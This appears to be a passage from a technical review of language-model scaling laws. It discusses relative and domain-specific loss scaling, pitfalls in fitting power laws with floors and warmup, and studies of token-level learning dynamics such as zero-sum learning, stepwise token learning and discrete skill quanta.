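Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models on three corpora and measured how the ratio of two losses changes with compute. They describe the ratio as γ·F^(Δβ), where F is the compute, γ the initial ratio and Δβ the difference between the two losses' exponents. For models trained on Nemotron-CC, a mixture of real and rephrased web pages, a hundredfold increase in compute reduced the loss from 3.16 to about 1.61 bits per byte on humanities exam questions and from 2.45 to 1.56 on science and engineering questions, so the gap almost closed.

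Among regional varieties of written English, the disparity with American English shrank by 0.3 to 0.5% per tenfold increase in compute for Canadian English, but grew by 0.5 to 0.9% for Sri Lankan English and by 0.3 to 0.8% for Nigerian English.

These laws have no floor, so a changing ratio between the losses on two texts need not mean that the model learns them at different rates. If the two losses had the same exponent but different floors, their ratio would also change, moving towards the ratio of the floors.

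The test more relevant to a single run kept the model at 40 million parameters and changed only the number of training tokens. The ratios between the losses on the regional varieties stayed almost constant. If the loss on one text is always c times the loss on another, both curves have the same exponent, and the floor and coefficient of one are c times those of the other. A law fitted on American English would then need only one new constant, c, to predict the loss on Nigerian English. However, Held and colleagues tested this on only one small model, and all the texts were in English.

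### When the loss on a domain rises

Sometimes the loss on one domain rises while the loss on another keeps falling. The clearest example is *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026), which modeled cells instead of text and scored every pre-training run on two validation sets. The loss on held-out data from the training collection fell smoothly to the end. The loss on control cells from a different benchmark fell sharply at first, then rose for the rest of the run and finished above its starting value. This happened at every model size and amount of data. A loss-to-loss law with a positive κ can't describe such a pair, because it requires both losses to fall together.

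A change in the training data can have a similar effect. *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (2025) studied models that switched from one training set to another. Its law described the losses on those two sets but not on others. A weighted sum did predict the loss on a third set:

L_third = λ₁·L_old + λ₂·L_new

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ depend only on the datasets. After the switch, the loss on the old data rises and the loss on the new data falls. The loss on the third set of text rises if that text mostly resembles the old data and falls if it mostly resembles the new data. The loss on text shifts in a similar way in the vision-language experiments described earlier.

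A power law with a floor cannot rise, but an optimiser will still fit one to a rising curve. Suppose the loss on a domain falls and then returns to its starting value:

| Tokens (billions) | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured loss | 2.60 | 2.50 | 2.45 | 2.45 | 2.50 | 2.60 |
| Best fit that never rises | 2.60 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

A least-squares fit to the bottom row makes the exponent as large as the optimiser allows. The fitted floor is 2.50, above the 2.45 the model had already reached, and the forecast stays at 2.50 while the real loss keeps rising. The mistake would be visible in the residuals, which go from negative to strongly positive over the last four points. If the loss levels off without rising, the formula fits well, but nobody can tell from the curve whether the model has reached the entropy of the text or has run out of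 relevant training data.

The average loss can also fall while the loss on one domain rises. If this domain made up 5% of a validation set, its rise of 0.15 nats would add only 0.0075 nats to the average, and falling losses on the other domains could easily outweigh that.

### What a second web-text set can test

If a law fitted on one set of web pages also predicts the loss on another, the result probably does not depend on which documents were used. Xiong and colleagues' law, for example, fitted the losses on the Pile and on C4 news about equally well. But two sets of web pages share most of their vocabulary and patterns, so their loss curves could agree even if the curve for code were quite different.

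Two models with almost the same loss on one web validation set can have very different losses on another set. The Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu and the one trained on the Pile have losses of 3.77 and 3.76 nats on RefinedWeb, but their losses on the Pile differ by 1.27 nats.

The form of the law seems to extend beyond ordinary web text. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) found that the validation loss of 117 models fell smoothly as model size and training data increased. In *SuperValid* (2026), the loss on a validation set built to differ from the training data also followed a regular scaling curve for models with 10 to 324 million active parameters. Neither result implies that constants fitted on web pages would predict these losses. There is even less evidence for other languages, because the loss-to-loss studies above used mainly English text, code and mathematics.

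The choice of validation set can also affect engineering decisions. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) used laws fitted to held-out training documents to choose a learning rate and a batch size of 16 million. In a test on 2 trillion tokens, halving the batch size and adjusting the learning rate raised the average benchmark score from 63.98% to 64.44%. The developers then compared rankings of models by loss with rankings by benchmark score. Agreement was 42% for the held-out training documents, 87% for selected web pages, 93% for benchmark data and 94% for selected code. The figure for code is partly a result of selection, because the developers chose those sets for their agreement with programming benchmarks.

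Testing a law on new text requires no further training if the checkpoints still exist. A researcher can take about ten checkpoints from across the fitting window, measure their loss on code or another language, and fit E_y, K and κ while keeping the original law fixed. Holding out the latest checkpoints from this fit tests whether the relation between the two losses extrapolates. If the training mixture changes later in the run, the researcher has to measure the relation again.

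## What does a good fit reveal about how the model learns?

A formula can forecast the loss even if the researcher using it doesn't know why it works. Some researchers also treat the fitted constants as evidence about how the model learns, for example by taking a bend in the curve as the point where training enters a new phase. Two recent studies examine the loss on individual tokens instead of the average. One attributes a sudden slowdown to conflict between tokens, and the other attributes the smooth decline to abrupt improvements on many individual tokens.

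### An abrupt slowdown early in training

Mircea and colleagues trained six models of 14 to 472 million parameters for 262,144 steps, or about 137 billion tokens, at a constant learning rate after a warmup of 2,000 steps. On logarithmic axes, each loss curve looked like a steep straight line followed by a much flatter one. They call the change "loss deceleration" and fitted the broken power law with one break, where t is the step:

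L(t) = a + b·t^(−c₀)·(1 + (t/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

They then reduced the constants to three quantities. The break step is t_d = d₁. The break loss, L_d = b·d₁^(−c₀), is the loss where the two straight lines cross. The late slope, r_d = c₀ + c₁, is the steepness of the second line. After T steps, the loss is approximately L_d·(t_d/T)^(r_d). They also fitted two published models, OLMo 1B and 7B:

| Parameters | Break loss | Break step | Late slope | Final loss from formula | Measured final loss |
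|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 4.05 | 5,900 | 0.013 | 3.86 | 3.88 |
| 37 million | 3.60 | 5,900 | 0.016 | 3.39 | 3.40 |
| 78 million | 3.38 | 5,900 | 0.020 | 3.14 | 3.15 |
| 144 million | 3.25 | 6,000 | 0.023 | 2.98 | 2.99 |
| 285 million | 3.14 | 5,300 | 0.025 | 2.85 | 2.87 |
| 472 million | 3.16 | 4,600 | 0.035 | 2.77 | 2.80 |
| OLMo 1B | 2.86 | 3,700 | 0.034 | 2.39 | 2.40 |
| OLMo 7B | 2.64 | 4,600 | 0.053 | 2.04 | 2.03 |

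With small exceptions, the loss curves of larger models break at a lower loss and fall faster afterwards. The 472-million-parameter model's final loss was 1.08 nats lower than the smallest model's, and 0.89 of that difference was present at the break. Much of it arose earlier, since the larger model's loss was already 1.40 nats lower at step 32.

### Could an unsubtracted floor cause the break?

Leaving the floor in the loss also flattens the curve on logarithmic axes. Mircea and colleagues state in their appendix that they set the floor a to zero because this made the fits more stable, so their late slopes are slopes of the total loss.

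The width of the break shows that a floor alone cannot produce the whole curve. A break that only imitates a floor has f₁ = 1/c₀, as shown earlier. The six models have early slopes of 0.17 to 0.23, so they would need an f₁ between 4 and 6, but the fitted values are 0.20 to 0.44. When f₁ is 0.20, most of the bend takes place while the step count grows by a factor of 2.4, whereas an f₁ of 5 would require the step count to grow by a factor of more than a billion.

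A floor and a warmup together come much closer. The 2,000-step warmup puts these runs 1,000 steps behind ones that start at the peak rate. The curve

2.94 + 52.6·(t − 1,000)^(−0.55)

has no break, but it stays within 0.06 nats of the broken power law fitted to the 144-million-parameter model from step 2,000 to the end. The broken power law's own typical error was about 1.5%, or 0.05 nats. The exponent of 0.55 is higher than usual and the curve fails during the warmup. Still, the loss after the warmup can be explained almost as well without an abrupt change in learning. Varying the length of the warmup would be a direct test. OLMo 7B had a warmup of 5,000 steps instead of 2,000, and Mircea and colleagues themselves suggest this as the reason why its break came later than OLMo 1B's.

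The floor also affects the comparison between sizes, because a larger model has a lower floor and its total loss therefore has a steeper slope even if the exponent is the same. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the average slope from step 5,900 to the end would be 0.034 for 14 million parameters and 0.048 for 472 million. The measured slope increases proportionally more, from 0.013 to 0.035, so the floor probably explains only part of the increase.

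Repeating the runs with a cosine schedule revealed another problem, which is that the later part of the loss curve can move the fitted break. For the 144-million-parameter model, the break moved from step 6,000 to step 4,712, and the loss at the break rose from 3.25 to 3.35. But the cosine schedule's learning rate was still above 99.9% of its peak at step 6,000, so the two runs had trained almost identically up to then, and the difference must have come from later steps. The late slope rose from 0.023 to 0.036, slightly above the slope of the 472-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate.

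### Zero-sum learning

Mircea and colleagues explain the slowdown by what they call zero-sum learning, in which an update that improves some tokens makes others worse. Let Δℓᵢ be the change in the loss on token i between two checkpoints, and n the number of tokens. They measure interference by

D = 1 − |Σ Δℓᵢ| / Σ |Δℓᵢ|

and the average size of the changes by M = Σ |Δℓᵢ| / n. The change in the average loss is then

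|ΔL| = M·(1 − D)

If one token's loss falls by 0.5 nats and another's rises by 0.3, M is 0.4, D is 0.75 and the average loss falls by 0.1. D is 0 if all the losses change in the same direction and 1 if the changes cancel completely.

"Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws" compares checkpoints at steps t and 2t. Between the two, the loss falls on some tokens and rises on others. M is the average size of these changes, and D is the fraction of them that cancels out, so the net improvement is M(1 − D). During the slowdown in loss improvement, M fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which reduces progress by a factor of 1.5. D rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which reduces it by a factor of 10. Larger models had less of this cancellation after the break in the loss curve.

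They attribute the interference to the tokens' gradients, which show how each parameter should change to reduce the loss on each token. These gradients increasingly opposed each other until about the break. The researchers also checked whether updates were overshooting the best parameter values for some tokens. Overshooting seems unlikely, because the loss surface along the updates became flatter after the break.

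The measurements show that conflict and slowdown occur together, but not that the conflict causes the slowdown. The split into M and D is true by definition, so if the average loss improves more slowly while single tokens keep fluctuating, D has to rise. Similarly, the tokens' gradients cancel exactly at any minimum of the average loss, even if every token could still be predicted better on its own, so growing opposition between them may only mean that the easy improvements have run out.

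### Tokens that are learned in steps

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, published in June 2026, follows the same tokens of validation text through training. The loss on a typical token stays high, drops over a short interval and then levels off. The researchers describe this with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

ℓᵢ(t) ≈ ℓᵢ,post + Δᵢ·[1 − σ(λᵢ·(t − τᵢ))], with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

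Here ℓᵢ,post is the final level, Δᵢ now stands for the total drop, λᵢ is its sharpness, and τᵢ is the learning time, the middle of the drop. The rate at which the token's loss falls is a pulse around τᵢ:

Δᵢ·λᵢ·σ(λᵢ·(t − τᵢ))·[1 − σ(λᵢ·(t − τᵢ))]

Shifting all the pulses to the same centre and averaging them gives a shared pulse g. If p(τ) is the distribution of learning times, the average loss should fall at the rate

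−dL/dt ≈ ∫ p(τ)·g(t − τ) dτ

A narrow pulse makes this rate nearly proportional to the number of tokens the model is learning at step t. For the average to follow a power law with exponent α, p(τ) must fall as τ^(−(α+1)). With α = 0.3, the model would learn about a twentieth as many tokens per thousand steps at step 100,000 as at step 10,000.

The researchers tested this on more than 110 runs. The main loss trajectory came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens. They also trained 50 models of 290 million parameters on 1 to 35 billion tokens, and 60 models of roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each. The horizontal axis showed the amount of data for the first group and model size for the second, instead of the training step. In all three cases, the learning times had a long tail, and the reconstructed slopes closely followed the measured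 ones in the plots.

The only numerical scores reported are for models with 19 million parameters trained on 3 billion tokens. Across four combinations of training data and tokeniser, the reconstruction had an R² of 0.955 to 0.988. A high R² is easy to reach here because the slope changes so much during a run. Any falling curve can be written as a sum of small steps, so the reconstruction does not prove that the model learns tokens in steps. The single-token curves are better evidence because the same token's loss dropped at similar times in runs with different seeds.

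The order of learning is plausible too. On average, the model learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages early, and tokens from code last. It also learned tokens later if they were rare or if it could predict them well only from a long context. The average pulse had nearly the same shape for all these kinds of text.

### Changing the learning times

The same study used the learning times to adjust the training data partway through a run. The researchers trained a 290-million-parameter model and estimated learning times for a billion candidate tokens. They ranked text samples by the share of their tokens learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and continued training from step 2,000 with more of the highest-ranked samples and fewer of the lowest-ranked. The validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mixture. However, the curve fitted to the training loss had a higher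 floor, so a short-term advantage may not last.

An experiment on artificial arithmetic problems gives stronger evidence. The researchers set each problem's difficulty by the length of its expression, from 1 to 10. When all lengths were equally common, the average loss fell almost in a straight line rather than following a power law, although the model still learned short expressions first. The model, optimiser and type of problem were ordinary, so the mixture of difficulties seems to have determined the shape of the curve.

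They then stopped a run at three points and added problems from different parts of the learning order. The most useful problems were those that the original run had learned soon after the stopping point, so at later stopping points the most useful problems were later in the order. Moving 10% of the training data to such problems let the model reach a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast. Its learning times moved earlier while the height of the pulses hardly changed, as the explanation predicts.

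### The limits of one sigmoid per token

A sigmoid has only one drop, so if a token's loss drops twice during a run, fitting one sigmoid may put the learning time between the drops, when the loss was flat. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, found a similar pattern across the Pythia models, where the losses of most single tokens improved at several model sizes. They call such tokens polygenic, by analogy with traits that depend on many genes.

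The loss on some tokens also rises during training. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* allows for this by letting Δᵢ be negative, but a sigmoid cannot describe a token that the model learns, forgets and learns again. The researchers treat the sigmoid as a simple way to find the main drop in a noisy curve, not as an exact law.

### Discrete skills

Michaud and colleagues offer a reason why improvements might come in steps. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of indivisible skills or facts, called quanta, which it has either learned or not. If the k-th most useful skill helps with a share of the text proportional to k^(−(α+1)), a model with the first n skills has an excess loss proportional to

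Σ k^(−(α+1)), summed over all k > n, which is roughly n^(−α)/α

If the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often it is useful, the n-th skill takes n^(α+1) steps, up to a constant. After S steps, the model has learned about S^(1/(α+1)) skills, and the excess loss falls as S^(−α/(α+1)). The loss of Hutter's memorising learner falls with the same exponent, but that learner needs only a single example to learn a feature.

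One test of the idea trained a small network on 500 artificial subtasks, each of which was to tell whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd number of ones. The loss on each subtask dropped suddenly after a plateau, while the average loss fell smoothly. With α = 0.4, the predicted exponent was 0.29, but the measured one was 0.45. The network learned rare subtasks faster than expected, with a learning time proportional to the frequency raised to −0.81 instead of −1. Correcting for this raises the prediction only to 0.35. Using the formula to infer α from the fitted exponent of 0.45 would give 0.82, about twice the true value, even though the skills were discrete by design.

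The evidence from language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by the similarity of their gradients, and many groups had a clear theme, such as continuing a numerical sequence. The sizes of the groups fell with a slope of −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything is learned in discrete pieces, and that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation for language models.

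### Do the explanations compete?

Zero-sum learning and stepwise drops in token loss can both occur in the same run. After the break, M = 0.5 and D = 0.95, so the average loss falls by 0.025 nats each time the number of steps doubles. The median drop for a token in the sigmoid study was about 0.8 nats. Both results would hold if 3% of tokens went through such a drop while the losses of the others rose and fell by about half a nat and cancelled out. The two studies used different models and text, so this only checks that their results are compatible. It suggests that most of the measured interference could come from tokens that the model isn't learning at that time.

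The quanta could explain why tokens have different learning times. A token that depends on a rare skill would be learned late. The sigmoid study offers a similar explanation based on the nested structure of language, in which there are many complex patterns but each is rare.

There is real disagreement about where the power law comes from. In the softmax theory of Liu and colleagues, described earlier, it needs no power law in the data, and the exponent is 1/3 whatever the frequencies of the skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* keeps the skills but changes their timing, as the table shows:

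| Explanation | Origin of the power law | Exponent in steps | What else it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quanta | Frequencies of skills | α/(α+1) | Sudden learning, common skills first |
| Domino model | Frequencies of skills | α | Learning n skills takes time proportional to n |
| Softmax | Difficulty of matching peaked distributions | 1/3 | Growth in the size of the softmax inputs |
| Quadratic loss | Many flat directions | Depends on the curvatures | Steep directions settle first |

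*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) introduces the Domino model partly because the quanta formula usually underestimates the scaling exponent for training steps. It does not present the model as a full description of scaling.

### Why the curve cannot choose between them

A power law with a floor can match every row of the table, because the exponent is a free parameter and an error in the floor can offset an error in the exponent. Even an exponent of exactly 1/3 would not show which row is right, because the quanta model also gives 1/3 when α = 0.5.

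The same curve can also have different causes within one small model. In the one-layer network of Liu and colleagues, the loss normally falls as a power law with an exponent of 1/3 because the weights grow. When they added weight decay, the weights almost stopped growing, but in some runs the loss still followed the same law. They conclude that the weights must have changed direction, and that this caused the loss to fall.

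*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* therefore looks at more than the loss. In its small models, a softmax in the middle of the network leads to the same exponent as one at the end, so the loss alone cannot show which is limiting training. However, the inputs to the softmax that is limiting training should keep growing with an exponent of 1/3. In the Pythia models, the softmax inputs in some attention heads grew this way late in training, while those to the final softmax did not. This is better evidence than another close fit to the loss, although it comes from observation rather than intervention.

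### Abrupt learning under a smooth curve

A smooth curve of average loss is also poor evidence that abilities develop smoothly. Suppose a model suddenly learns a skill that matters for one token in a thousand, and its loss on those tokens falls from 3 nats to zero. The average loss falls by only 0.003 nats, which is about the size of the residuals of a good fit.

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes such a case in BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. When the researchers suppressed a syntactic structure in its attention, the model learned another strategy. Its validation loss then fell gradually while the model improved in sudden jumps, first with long stretches of context and then with shorter ones.

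Even the loss on single tokens can hide abrupt learning. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained a 9-million-parameter model to add three-digit numbers. They grouped the answer tokens by the shape of their loss curves. The groups corresponded to digit positions, but none corresponded to carrying a 1 from the previous digit, since at most 51% of the tokens in any group involved a carry.

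Kangaslahti and colleagues then split each change in a token's loss into parts caused by movement in different directions in parameter space. When they grouped the tokens by the resulting curves, 97% of the tokens in one group involved a carry. About 36% of the groups showed a sudden improvement after the ordinary loss had levelled off, compared with none before they split the changes. A 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia showed similar sudden changes for some grammatical constructions. The method requires very frequent checkpoints, so they used it only on small models.

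Two models with the same loss can also have different abilities. Mircea and colleagues compared OLMo 1B checkpoints from after the break with OLMo 7B checkpoints from before or during it that had the same loss. The smaller model usually did better on other tasks.

### When a fitted constant describes a mechanism

A constant in a formula describes a mechanism only if changing the mechanism changes the constant as predicted. The prediction has to include which constant will change, in which direction, and preferably by how much. Everything else that affects the constant has to stay the same, including the text used to measure the loss.

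This last condition matters when comparing late slopes. Mircea and colleagues found that a model trained on longer sequences had a steeper late slope than one trained on shorter sequences. But they measured the loss on the training batches, where longer sequences give the model more context. When they measured both models on the same held-out sequences of 1,024 tokens, the improvement disappeared.

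The arithmetic experiment gives better evidence for learning times, because more practice on the right problems made them earlier and left the pulses almost unchanged. No comparable test exists for zero-sum learning. Mircea and colleagues found that training with the AdEMAMix optimiser usually caused less interference after the break than training with the standard AdamW, and gave a late slope of 0.050 instead of 0.043. This fits their explanation, but the two optimisers differ in other ways, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

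A more direct test would reduce the opposition between gradients while keeping the learning rate, data and warmup the same. If D fell from 0.95 to 0.90 and M stayed at 0.5, the loss would fall twice as fast. If M also halved, the loss would fall no faster, so the conflict between tokens would not have been what slowed the model down.
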